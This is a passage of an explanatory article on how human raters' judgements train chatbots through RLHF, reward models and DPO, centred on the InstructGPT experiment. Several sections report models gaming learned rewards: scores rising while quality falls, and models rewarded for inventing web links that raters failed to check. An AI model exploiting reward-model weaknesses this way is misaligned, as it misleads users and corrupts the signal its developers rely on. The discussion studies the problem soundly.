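# Human Feedback in Generative AI and Whether Raters Make Models More Rational

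## Language models, fine-tuning and the work of raters

Human feedback in generative AI is the judgement people supply while a developer trains a model. Some people write answers for the model to imitate. Others pick the better of two answers from the model, or score each answer. Papers call the paid workers who do this labelers, annotators or trainers; "rater" covers them all. Since 2022 their judgements have shaped how chatbots behave, mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters would choose. The developer then trains the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

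Many practitioners conclude from this that human intelligence is a core ingredient of artificial intelligence. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that to reach what people want, developers "have to get humans in the system". This conclusion involves three separate questions. Is human feedback necessary for a useful model, or is it one option among several? Does it make a model more rational, so that it reasons soundly and chooses consistently, or only more pleasing to its raters? And what follows for human-in-the-loop systems, which require a person's input or approval?

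### What a base model does with a question

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token. Tokens are words or parts of words. To write, the program picks a probable token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its predictions come close to the actual contents of a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Nobody has to mark this text as good or bad, because the text itself supplies the correct next token. Pretraining produces a base model.

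A base model therefore continues whatever text it is given, including a question. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI attributed the unhelpful outputs of GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter base model from 2020, partly to training that rewarded predicting the next word rather than doing the user's task. In one example OpenAI published, the prompt was "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." Instead of an explanation, GPT-3 produced four similar requests, for accounts of gravity, relativity, the Big Bang and evolution that a six-year-old could follow. Leike told Axios that the model was guessing a pattern, as if the prompt had appeared on a random webpage. On a webpage, such a line might well belong to a list of exercises, where the most likely continuation is another exercise, so GPT-3's output was consistent with its training.

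Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave similar examples in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. When they asked GPT-3 what a certain list did in a short computer program, it wrote four multiple-choice options. When they asked in French for a story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story assignments, also in French. They chose these prompts to make the contrast vivid but did not select among the outputs, and they noted that GPT-3 answered the programming question about half the time. More careful prompting also helped. The base model often has the ability to do a task but does not reliably treat a request as something to carry out.

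Fine-tuning trains a base model further on a smaller, chosen set of data or rewards, adjusting the same parameters that pretraining set. The fine-tuned model still produces one token after another, but an answer is now the probable continuation of a question. OpenAI named its fine-tuned GPT-3 InstructGPT. Given the Moon prompt, InstructGPT wrote a sentence about people who went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them home for everyone to see.

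### What a rater does

In RLHF, much of the chosen data comes from people working through a queue of small tasks on a website. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes one such task in unusual detail. The raters judged short summaries of posts from Reddit, a discussion site. In one post, a 20-year-old man wants tips for his first ever date, which is tomorrow. He is nervous, and will be cycling to the beach with a girl he met at a festival a few days ago. One model summarised this as a date at the beach with a girl he had met a few days before, with a request for advice on what to bring and what to do. Another model's summary described him as cycling to the beach on his first ever date, a bit nervous and excited, and hoping for tips.

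A rater who receives a pair like this first reads the two summaries without the post and writes down what each one seems to mean. The researchers added this step because someone who already knows the story can easily miss that a summary is ambiguous. Then the rater reads the post and marks, on a nine-point scale, how confident they are that one summary is better than the other. The instructions list six qualities, roughly in order of weight: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. According to the instructions, raters will learn to weigh these through practice and feedback, without a formula. For the beach post, a rater who puts essence first would probably prefer the summary that mentions a first date. The website would then store the rater's position on the scale, but not the reason for it unless the rater added a comment.

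The InstructGPT raters, a team of about 40 contractors, had a broader job because the prompts could ask for almost anything. Each rater read an instruction and one model answer, gave the answer an overall score from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. After scoring each of the four to nine answers to an instruction, the rater ranked them from best to worst and was welcome to tie any that seemed equally good.

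Ouyang and colleagues published an excerpt of the guidance for raters, and it shows how much judgement the job takes. An answer should be helpful, truthful and harmless. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a good answer rejects the premise rather than just calling the matter unclear. Truthfulness and harmlessness usually matter more than helpfulness, but a much more helpful answer may be rated higher if it is only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject is not a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. In borderline cases, raters should ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

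Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the finished models, but helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data. A rater's choice therefore reflects the priorities of whoever wrote the instructions as well as the rater's own, and the researchers acknowledged that they had influenced the raters' labels. Raters had not written most of the prompts they judged, so they also had to guess from a few lines of text what an unknown customer wanted.

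### Four kinds of human input

A demonstration is an answer that a person writes for the model to imitate. It is the richest form of input because it fixes the wording, length, tone and facts all at once, but it does not show which of these matter. Stiennon and colleagues pointed out that training by imitation does not distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as a different choice among synonyms. It also pulls the model towards every demonstration, including the poor ones. Demonstrations also require someone who can produce the behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one, whose movements a person could hardly demonstrate.

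In such cases, people only need to recognise good behaviour when they see it. In a comparison, a rater chooses the better of two answers to the same prompt. A single comparison provides very little information, because it records neither the reason for the choice nor how much better the chosen answer is. Some interfaces do ask how strong the preference is, on scales of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce the reply to a win or loss before training. To compensate, they collect many comparisons. Ranking four answers yields six, and ranking nine yields thirty-six. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often incorrect, because it only has to be better than the alternatives on the screen, and every answer on the screen may be wrong.

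A rating is a score for a single answer, such as a number from 1 to 7 or the thumbs up and thumbs down that chatbots offer their users. Unlike comparisons, ratings can show that both answers are bad or that both are excellent. But raters have trouble using a scale consistently, and may give the same answer a 5 in the morning and a 4 in the afternoon. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Lambert writes that the usual compromise is to train on rankings and keep the ratings as supplementary information.

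Finally, a rubric is a written list of criteria for grading an answer. The accuracy rubric for the Reddit summaries gives 1 to a summary that is completely wrong, 4 to one with at least one substantial claim that the post does not support, and 7 to one with no incorrect or misleading statement. Any unsupported detail caps the score at 5. Because the criteria are written down, another person or a program can apply them to answers that the rubric's author never saw. In *Scaling Up AI Alignment*, Singh (2026) sees promise in rubrics because people state their standards directly, whereas most current methods have to infer those standards from many choices. She adds that getting people to put good criteria into words is not easy.

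### From expert systems to ChatGPT

Singh compares the history of AI's reliance on people to a pendulum. The expert systems of the 1970s relied almost entirely on human input. Specialists worked out rules, which were entered by hand into a knowledge base, and a program called an inference engine consulted them. By the 2020s the leading systems learned by predicting held-out parts of their own data, with little or no human guidance. Learning from comparisons brought people back in at a different point in the process.

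Learning from human feedback took its modern form in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Somebody has to define the reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how. Christiano and colleagues, working at OpenAI and DeepMind, gave the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. They proposed learning the reward from people. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, watched pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip, taking three to five seconds per choice. With about 700 choices, simulated robots performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward.

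Raters made 5,500 choices for each of seven Atari games. In most of the games, training on these choices worked as well as, or slightly worse than, training on automatic choices based on the real game score. In Qbert the program never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing. In the racing game Enduro it did better than a standard program trained on the score, because raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, even when it did not raise the score.

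The best-known result was a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from about 900 choices, made in under an hour. The researchers made those choices themselves, so the backflip is weaker evidence about ordinary raters than the other tasks are. They also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, and OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reported that the resulting backflip was much less elegant. A year later, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) combined demonstrations, available from the start, with comparisons collected during training. Chatbot developers later used the same combination.

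In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues applied human feedback to language by training a model of 1.3 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using raters' comparisons of summaries. People preferred its summaries to those of the original Reddit posters 61% of the time. A model ten times as large, trained only by imitation, was preferred 43% of the time. Some of the gain came from length, because the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries. Correcting for this lowered their preference scores by about 5 points but did not remove the advantage.

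In January 2022, InstructGPT extended the method from one task to whatever requests OpenAI's customers submitted. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 (HISTORY.com, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, 2025). It trained ChatGPT with the same methods and a new kind of demonstration, in which trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with access to a model's suggestions.

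The work has changed since then. Lambert, whose book describes practice as of 2026, writes that carefully written human answers drove the early systems, while developers now use people mainly for prompts and for tasks at the edge of what models can do. Collecting comparisons is still a business of its own, and a contract of about $500,000 is considered small. The share of preference data for the newest models that comes from people rather than other models is not public. Anyone measuring what human feedback contributes therefore has to rely on older systems whose makers published their methods, especially InstructGPT.

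## How raters' choices become a training signal

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three steps. It first trained GPT-3 to imitate people's answers to about 13,000 prompts. Raters then ranked several model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on about 31,000 prompts without human judgements, using the reward model's scores for its answers. Ouyang and colleagues reported these figures. Most later methods are variations on the same three steps.

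The first two steps work by lowering a loss, a number that grows as a model's output moves away from a target. Training changes the model's parameters a little at a time in the direction that reduces the loss.

### Imitating demonstrations

Training on demonstrations, which developers call supervised fine-tuning (SFT), works like pretraining, except that the text to predict is a person's answer to a prompt. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token the person wrote. It is 3.0 for a probability of 5%, 0.7 for 50%, and 0 for 100%.

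OpenAI trained its model on the demonstrations 16 times over. After the first pass, the loss on demonstrations outside the training set began to rise, which usually means that a model is memorising its examples. Ouyang and colleagues continued because raters' opinions of the answers and the reward model's scores both kept improving. How closely the model matched human wording was evidently a poor guide to what raters liked.

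*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) uses the example of a misconception that half of all people believe to show the problem with copying everything people write. A model should know about the misconception, but it should not repeat it in half of its answers on the subject. Comparisons let people select among the things a model can already write.

### From choices to scores

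A comparison supplies a winner and no target text. To learn from it, developers assume that every answer has a hidden score, and that raters pick the higher-scoring answer more often as the gap between the two scores widens. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(rater picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

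where e is about 2.718. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap, s(A) − s(B). It turns any gap into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compared this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Some versions of the formula multiply the gap by a rationality parameter, β, which expresses how closely the developer expects raters to follow the answers' true quality. The version above sets it to 1.

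The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's actual choice:

loss = −ln P(the choice the rater made)

Suppose 100 raters compare the same two answers and 73 of them pick A. The score gap that best fits these choices is ln(73/27), or about 1.0. It gives a loss of 0.31 for each rater who picks A and 1.31 for each rater who picks B. The average loss over all 100 raters is 0.58, and any other gap would make it higher.

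| Gap in A's favour | Loss when a rater picks A | Loss when a rater picks B | Average for 73 A and 27 B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.86 |

Each choice pushes the gap in favor of the option chosen, by an amount equal to the probability the formula gave the other option, so a surprising choice has a larger effect than an expected one. At a gap of 1.0, each of the 73 choices of A pushes the gap up by 0.27, and each of the 27 choices of B pushes it down by 0.73. The upward and downward pushes each total about 19.7, so the gap stays where it is.

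This gives careless choices a lot of influence. At a gap of 5, the formula gives a rater less than a 1% chance of picking the worse answer, but a tired rater may well do so more often. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, whatever the gap. This reduces the penalty for a wrong click at a gap of 5 from 5.0 to 2.9.

Only the gap between two answers' scores matters, so a single score means nothing by itself. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In *Rufus-Air*, an account of how a team at Amazon trained a chatbot, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a public reward model over several collections of human comparisons. In one collection, the winning answers averaged 17.1. In another, they averaged −4.2 but still scored higher than the losing answers, which averaged −8.4.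 For InstructGPT, OpenAI shifted the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero.

### Fitting the reward model

Real datasets rarely contain 100 verdicts on one pair. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described how Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, collected its early comparisons. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at every turn, picked one and continued the conversation from there. Each pair got one verdict, from the crowdworker in that conversation, so the reward model has to generalise from single verdicts on many different pairs.

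Scoring answers requires some grasp of language, so developers usually build the reward model from a language model. They take the model that has already learned from demonstrations and replace its last layer, which produces a probability for each token, with one that produces a single score for a prompt and answer. During training, they run both answers of each pair through the new model, compute the loss above, and adjust the parameters. OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for the InstructGPT model with 175 billion, partly because training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable.

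Rankings make it faster to collect comparisons. Ranking four answers from best to worst as A, B, C and D gives six comparisons: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. Suppose the reward model gives the four answers scores of 1.5, 0.5, 0 and −1. The six gaps are then 1, 1.5, 2.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 1, and the six losses average 0.26. The largest loss, 0.47, comes from B and C because their scores are closest together, so training will push hardest to separate them.

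The six comparisons are less informative than six separate judgements would be, because they come from one person in one sitting and each answer appears in three of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled comparisons from different rankings together, the reward model began to memorise them after a single pass. They got better results by keeping all the comparisons from a ranking together in training. This also took less computation, since the reward model had to process each answer only once.

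A reward model gives each answer one score, so its rankings would be consistent even if the raters had chosen by coin toss. If A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C. But most raters might prefer A to B, most B to C, and most C to A, perhaps because each pair draws attention to a different quality. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle. If the three majorities are equally large, the best fit gives all three answers the same score.

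Researchers can test a reward model on choices left out of its training. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the new raters' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters whose choices had been used in training and 50% for random guessing. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8.

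Bai and colleagues tested whether the score gaps also predicted how often people would choose the higher-scoring answer. For reward models trained only on comparisons of helpfulness, the predictions were very close to the Bradley-Terry curve. When the training data also included comparisons about harmful content, people chose the higher-scoring answer slightly more often than the gap implied.

### Reinforcement learning and its penalty

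In the reinforcement step, the language model receives a prompt and writes an answer, and the reward model returns one score for the whole answer. Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers that scored better than expected and lowers it for answers that scored worse. The expected score comes from another network, the value function, which OpenAI initialized as a copy of the reward model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that both Stiennon and Ouyang used, also limits how much any one update can change the model.

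Learning from scores in this way is slow, but there is no direct alternative. A model writes by picking separate tokens, so a change in the score cannot be traced smoothly back through those picks to the parameters. A single score also does not show where an answer went wrong. If one clause in a good summary is false, the penalty applies to every token in the summary, and only scores for many other answers can show which clause was at fault.

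The step takes none of the raters' time, because the reward model scores outputs in their place, but it requires computing power. For their 6.7-billion-parameter model, Stiennon and colleagues needed the equivalent of one graphics processor running for about 320 days.

Training does not maximise the score alone. It maximises the score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

reward for A = s(A) − λ × ln(p(A) / p₀(A))

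Here p(A) is the probability the model now gives to answer A, p₀(A) is the probability it gave before reinforcement learning began, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (Papers usually write β for this weight too, but it is unrelated to the rationality parameter.) If the model has become 20 times as likely to write an answer, the logarithm is about 3, and with λ at 0.2 the penalty is 0.6 points. The average of this logarithm over the model's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

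Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. First, the reward model was trained only on answers from models near the starting point, so its scores for very different text may be worthless. When they made the penalty too weak, scores kept rising while raters' opinion of the summaries fell, an effect called over-optimisation. Second, the penalty preserves variety, because without it the model would tend to answer in one high-scoring way.

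Rafailov and colleagues used a known mathematical result that shows what the penalty does. For any set of scores, the ideal model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(s/λ) and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Take a prompt with only two possible answers, where A leads B by 1.0 as in the example of the 100 raters. The share of the time that the ideal model gives answer A then depends on λ and on where the model started:

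| Strength of the penalty (λ) | Share of A if the model started at 50% | Share of A if the model started at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 94% |

If the model starts out giving A and B equally often and λ is 1, it ends up giving A exactly as often as raters picked it. With a weaker penalty it almost always gives A, although 27 raters in 100 preferred B. Reinforcement learning can therefore turn a moderate majority among raters into near-uniform behaviour by the model, to a degree that depends on the λ the developer chooses. With a strong penalty, however, a model that rarely wrote the better answer at the start still writes it less than a quarter of the time after training, as the right-hand column shows.

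Bai and colleagues found that, over much of their training, the gain in score rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model had moved from its starting point. Doubling the gain therefore meant moving about four times as far.

Even with the penalty, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 after reinforcement learning on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI reduced these declines by mixing ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement step, and raters liked the resulting answers about as much as before.

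### New rounds of comparisons

As the model improves, its answers become less like those the reward model was trained on. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of the method, traces the problem to the first batch of comparisons, which uses answers from the initial model and so includes few very good ones. This gives the reward model little basis for telling a good answer from an excellent one. Bai and colleagues saw signs of this when their reward model predicted people's choices less accurately for pairs in which both answers had high scores. They pointed out that such pairs are also harder to judge and have smaller gaps between the answers, so lack of data was only part of the explanation.

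The remedy is to collect comparisons on the improved model's answers, fit the reward model again, and repeat the reinforcement step. Anthropic did this roughly once a week for about five weeks, gathering 22,000 new helpfulness comparisons on top of an earlier 96,000. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models. Bai and colleagues also ran a comparison with the dataset size held fixed, which makes it less likely that the gain came from more data alone. But the crowdworkers had changed too, and had probably become better at the task, which complicates the result.

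Fresh comparisons also let people mark down the answers a model will find during training that score well for bad reasons, before it produces them more often. Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons as their models trained, and found that this kept their simulated robots and game players from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

Repeated rounds of data collection are expensive. According to Lambert, Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 stages. Comparisons for a smaller contract typically arrive in weekly batches over six weeks, and a team whose model has stopped improving may have to spend the last weeks collecting judgements on answers from a model it does not trust. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) wrote in *RLHF Workflow* that repeated rounds were widely reported to beat a single fixed dataset by a large margin, but that open-source projects could rarely afford them. Their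 recipe replaced the people in later rounds with a preference model trained on public comparisons, so human judgement shaped the result only through choices that people had made earlier about other models' answers.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues proposed a way to learn from comparisons without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the formula for the ideal model and solves it for the score:

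s(A) = λ × ln(p(A) / p₀(A)) + c

The constant c depends on the prompt and is the same for every answer to it. Computing c would mean adding up a term for every answer the model could possibly write, which is impractical. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores, and in the gap the constant disappears:

s(A) − s(B) = λ × [ln(p(A) / p₀(A)) − ln(p(B) / p₀(B))]

Everything on the right is a probability that a language model can compute directly. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and adjusts the language model itself to minimize the loss. An answer's score now measures how much more likely the model has become to write it.

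In the example of the 100 raters, if the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and λ is 0.5, the loss is smallest when the model gives answer A 88% of the time. This matches the middle row of the table above, so in the ideal case the two methods give the same result. The penalty no longer appears as a separate term, but it is still present because the formula measures every change against the starting model.

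For each comparison, a DPO update raises the probability of the winning answer and lowers that of the losing one. The update is large if the model's current probabilities imply the wrong order and small if they already imply the right one. Rafailov and colleagues considered this weighting important because a simpler version without it could make the model's writing become incoherent. They tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters, in tasks such as summarising and single-turn dialogue, and found it at least as good as PPO.

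In practice, the methods differ in which answers they learn from. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that DPO generates no new answers during training, which saves much of the work that PPO requires. But it also means that the model learns only from pairs that somebody has already judged. In the reinforcement step, the reward model can score answers generated after the raters finished, though it gets some of those scores badly wrong. DPO users who want judgements on the improved model's own answers have to collect a new batch of judgements.

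### What the signal leaves out

Because a comparison records neither the rater's reason nor the strength of the preference, the loss treats very different choices alike.

If the winning answer is more accurate, longer and politer than the losing one, that comparison supports all three qualities equally, and only other comparisons can separate them. Many comparisons together do reveal a good deal about what raters value. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved a summary, and their larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, nearly as often as a separate group of people preferred it (84.1%). When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that the wrong person was described as doing something, the reward model scored the correct version higher 97.2% of the time.

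The reward model had trouble separating length from quality. When an edit improved a summary but also shortened it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues suggested asking raters to explain their choices or correct the answers themselves, which would supply some of the reasons that a choice alone leaves out.

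Anthropic's interface recorded the strength of each preference, but Bai and colleagues used it only to discard the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight. In the Bradley-Terry model, a wide gap between two responses' scores means that many raters agree, however strongly they feel. If 73 raters slightly prefer A for its tone and 27 reject it because it recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, the fitted gap still favours A by 1.0. The model does not distinguish those 27 objections from mistaken clicks.

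Developers also differ in how they handle raters' indecision. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for each side and dropped pairs that the rater could not compare. Anthropic's data contained no ties. These choices, made by developers rather than raters, affect the fitted scores.

Finally, anything a rater fails to notice can enter the signal only by accident. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful and asked them to reward only honest answers, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The crowdworkers often preferred answers with web addresses that did not work. Each such choice pushes the reward model toward giving extra points for links, whether or not they work. During reinforcement learning, the language model can then earn those points by inventing links.

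### How recent recipes combine the steps

By 2026, learning from comparisons had become one of several training stages. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on training after pretraining, gives the usual order as imitation of demonstrations, then training on preferences, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, also lists imitation, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical stages. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe that *OLMo-Detect* (2026) follows for its own models, uses the same sequence. The last stage of Tülu 3 needs no learned reward model because it uses mathematics problems with known answers and instructions that a program can verify.

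Some developers combine the two kinds of reward in a single stage. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a short reinforcement stage that uses automatic checks wherever a task allows them and a learned reward model for everything else. *FLOORA* (2026), which trains a model to draw floor plans, first uses layouts that architects have corrected, then adds the reward model's score to several automatic checks. The reward model's Bradley-Terry score has no fixed zero point or scale and can be any number, while the checks give values within fixed limits. The developers therefore have to rescale the score before adding the two, and the scale they choose affects how much the preferences count.

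Chang and colleagues train a model in eight stages: imitation, then reinforcement learning on reasoning, on coding and on following instructions, then three stages of practice with tools, and finally RLHF, the preference stage. They ordered the stages mainly by how easily a model could cheat the reward. A reward model that judges open-ended writing is easier to fool than a program that runs code, so they put RLHF last to give the model as little time as possible to find the reward model's weaknesses. They did not test every alternative order, and some of their conclusions rest on experience from training runs.

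The final stage raised the model's win rate against an older GPT-4 by 6.0 percentage points on difficult open-ended prompts and by 14.4 on creative writing, as judged by another language model. The other abilities monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. Training on an unfiltered set of prompts damaged the model's coding and instruction-following, and a more varied set made its scientific reasoning worse, because the reward model could not score the answers reliably.

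For the run they kept, Chang and colleagues used 75,815 prompts from conversations that Anthropic's crowdworkers held in 2022. All the scores came from the public reward model. The researchers hired no raters and did not train on the crowdworkers' choices, so any human judgement entered this stage indirectly, through the data used to train the reward model.

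## In what sense human feedback is a core ingredient

Spelled out, the practitioners' argument has four premises:

1. A base model predicts text and does not aim to help.
2. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer.
3. People recognise a good answer when they see one.
4. A model trained on their judgements also gives good answers to prompts that no rater has seen.

The conclusion is that a useful model needs human judgement. The best-documented test is InstructGPT, for which OpenAI trained copies of GPT-3 on raters' work and had people compare them with the original.

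### The InstructGPT experiment

Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts, and the researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings. Of the 19 contractors who later answered an anonymous survey, three-quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each.

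The contractors wrote about 11,300 of the 12,700 demonstration prompts themselves, because few customers were sending GPT-3 plain instructions at the time. OpenAI turned some instructions into several prompts by attaching different examples, so there were fewer separate tasks than prompts. Customers supplied four-fifths of the comparison prompts and all of the reinforcement prompts. When a contractor had written the prompt, the average demonstration was 38 tokens long, or about 30 words. All the demonstrations together, including those OpenAI held back for checking, came to about 620,000 tokens, roughly the length of five novels.

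For the main test, raters judged answers to prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion, a model more than 100 times its size. The largest InstructGPT also had 175 billion parameters, and it competed with several versions of GPT-3 of equal size:

| Version of GPT-3 | Share of comparisons that InstructGPT won |
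|---|---|
| Unaided | 85% |
| With a prompt that contained examples | 71% |
| Trained on the demonstrations only | 73% |
| Trained on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks | 78% |
| Trained on T0, another such collection | 79% |

The margins of error are two to four percentage points, so the 71% and 73% are too close to rank. Across all the researchers' tests, GPT-3 did worst unaided, better with a good prompt, and better still after training on demonstrations. The 73% measures only what the raters' comparisons added, since both models in that test had learned from demonstrations.

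Raters also checked for particular faults. When a task required the model to use only information in the prompt, as in summarising an article, InstructGPT invented content 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These figures pool the three sizes of model that OpenAI trained. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, the researchers called InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3 small but significant, though the 1.3-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

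The results on offensive text suggest that the training taught the model to follow instructions better rather than to avoid offensive text. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful reply, but this advantage disappeared without that request. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's answers were much more toxic than GPT-3's. InstructGPT also did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

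Training on human feedback also made the model worse at some tasks, and OpenAI reversed only part of this loss by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning step. InstructGPT then scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible ending for a passage, but still scored lower on two reading-comprehension tests and on translation. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, but this lowered the reward scores considerably and never fully recovered the losses on the reading tests.

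The raters who supplied the training data also judged the finished models, so their preference for InstructGPT might have shown only that it had learned the tastes of those 40 people. The researchers therefore hired a second group from the same vendors. These raters had written no training data and taken no screening test, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. This rules out the possibility that InstructGPT had learned only the first group's tastes, but both groups were paid workers, who are not typical of everyone who uses a chatbot.

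### How far each premise holds

Although GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, a person can write a prompt that makes a helpful answer the most likely continuation, for instance by opening with several requests that are each followed by a good reply. Two of the InstructGPT researchers each spent an hour looking for the best such opening, and the winner raised GPT-3's share of wins against InstructGPT from 15% to 29% without any change to its parameters. The raters still had some influence, because the researchers chose the prompt by its score from the reward model. A base model can therefore help people, but less well than InstructGPT, and only if somebody writes the prompt skilfully.

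The test prompts might also have been unfair to GPT-3, since customers had written them for early versions of InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results did not change significantly.

A program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem, but objective criteria are very hard to set for some other requests. Lecture slides from Northeastern University (2024) give the example of a user who wants a funny reply. OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended work. Writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the comparison prompts, while classification and question answering made up about 18%.

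The FLAN and T0 results support the premise for open-ended requests. Both collections consist largely of tasks that are easy to score automatically. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each, and the resulting models were only about as good as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt. They did worse than the model trained on fewer than 13,000 demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this to the kind of task in the public collections and to their lack of variety. InstructGPT also had an advantage because its training prompts and the test prompts came from the same service. The experiment therefore shows that well-matched human examples help far more than a large number of poorly matched ones. This is a narrower point than the claim that good answers have no formula.

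What raters reward depends partly on their instructions. One test question was what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. GPT-3's answer was that the pumpkin, being a strong magnet, would pull the cannonball in. InstructGPT's answer was that nobody could predict the outcome accurately, followed by some of the factors involved and several possibilities, including that the pumpkin would be obliterated. The researchers suspected that they had caused this hedging by telling raters to reward humility about what one knows. Most people would recognise InstructGPT's answer as the better one, but it is still a poor answer to an easy question. Raters' ability to recognise good answers is in greater doubt when the question is hard or the facts are difficult to check, which a later section discusses.

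The best-supported premise is that raters' judgements carry over to new prompts. The evidence covers new customers and new raters and, to some extent, new kinds of task. About 96% of the training data was in English and very little involved code, yet InstructGPT could often follow instructions in French and answer questions about programs. The researchers gave examples of these abilities but did not measure them, and the model often replied in English to instructions in other languages.

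They also found that InstructGPT could fail when a question had a false premise. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered theories, including that a sock might help the brain come out of its altered state. The researchers suspected that the training data contained few such questions, so the model had learned to answer questions without checking their premises.

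Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would not follow without the further claim that nothing else can replace people's judgements of model answers. The two best-known defences of human feedback include different versions of that claim.

### Centaurs and hidden labour

Some researchers describe models trained with human feedback as partly human. Saghafian (2023), in *Effective Generative AI*, wrote that the foundation of many generative AI tools had "quietly moved from pure machine learning algorithms to human-algorithm centaurs". Chess players used the word "centaur", the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth, for a team of a person and a computer. Saghafian and Idan (2024), in an expanded version with the same title, attributed the growth and success of language models to a great extent to this change.

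Their definition of a centaur has two parts. The system must learn from human intuition, meaning people's subjective preferences, opinions or decisions rather than labels that are simply right or wrong. It must also learn in a way they call symbiotic, which has three features:

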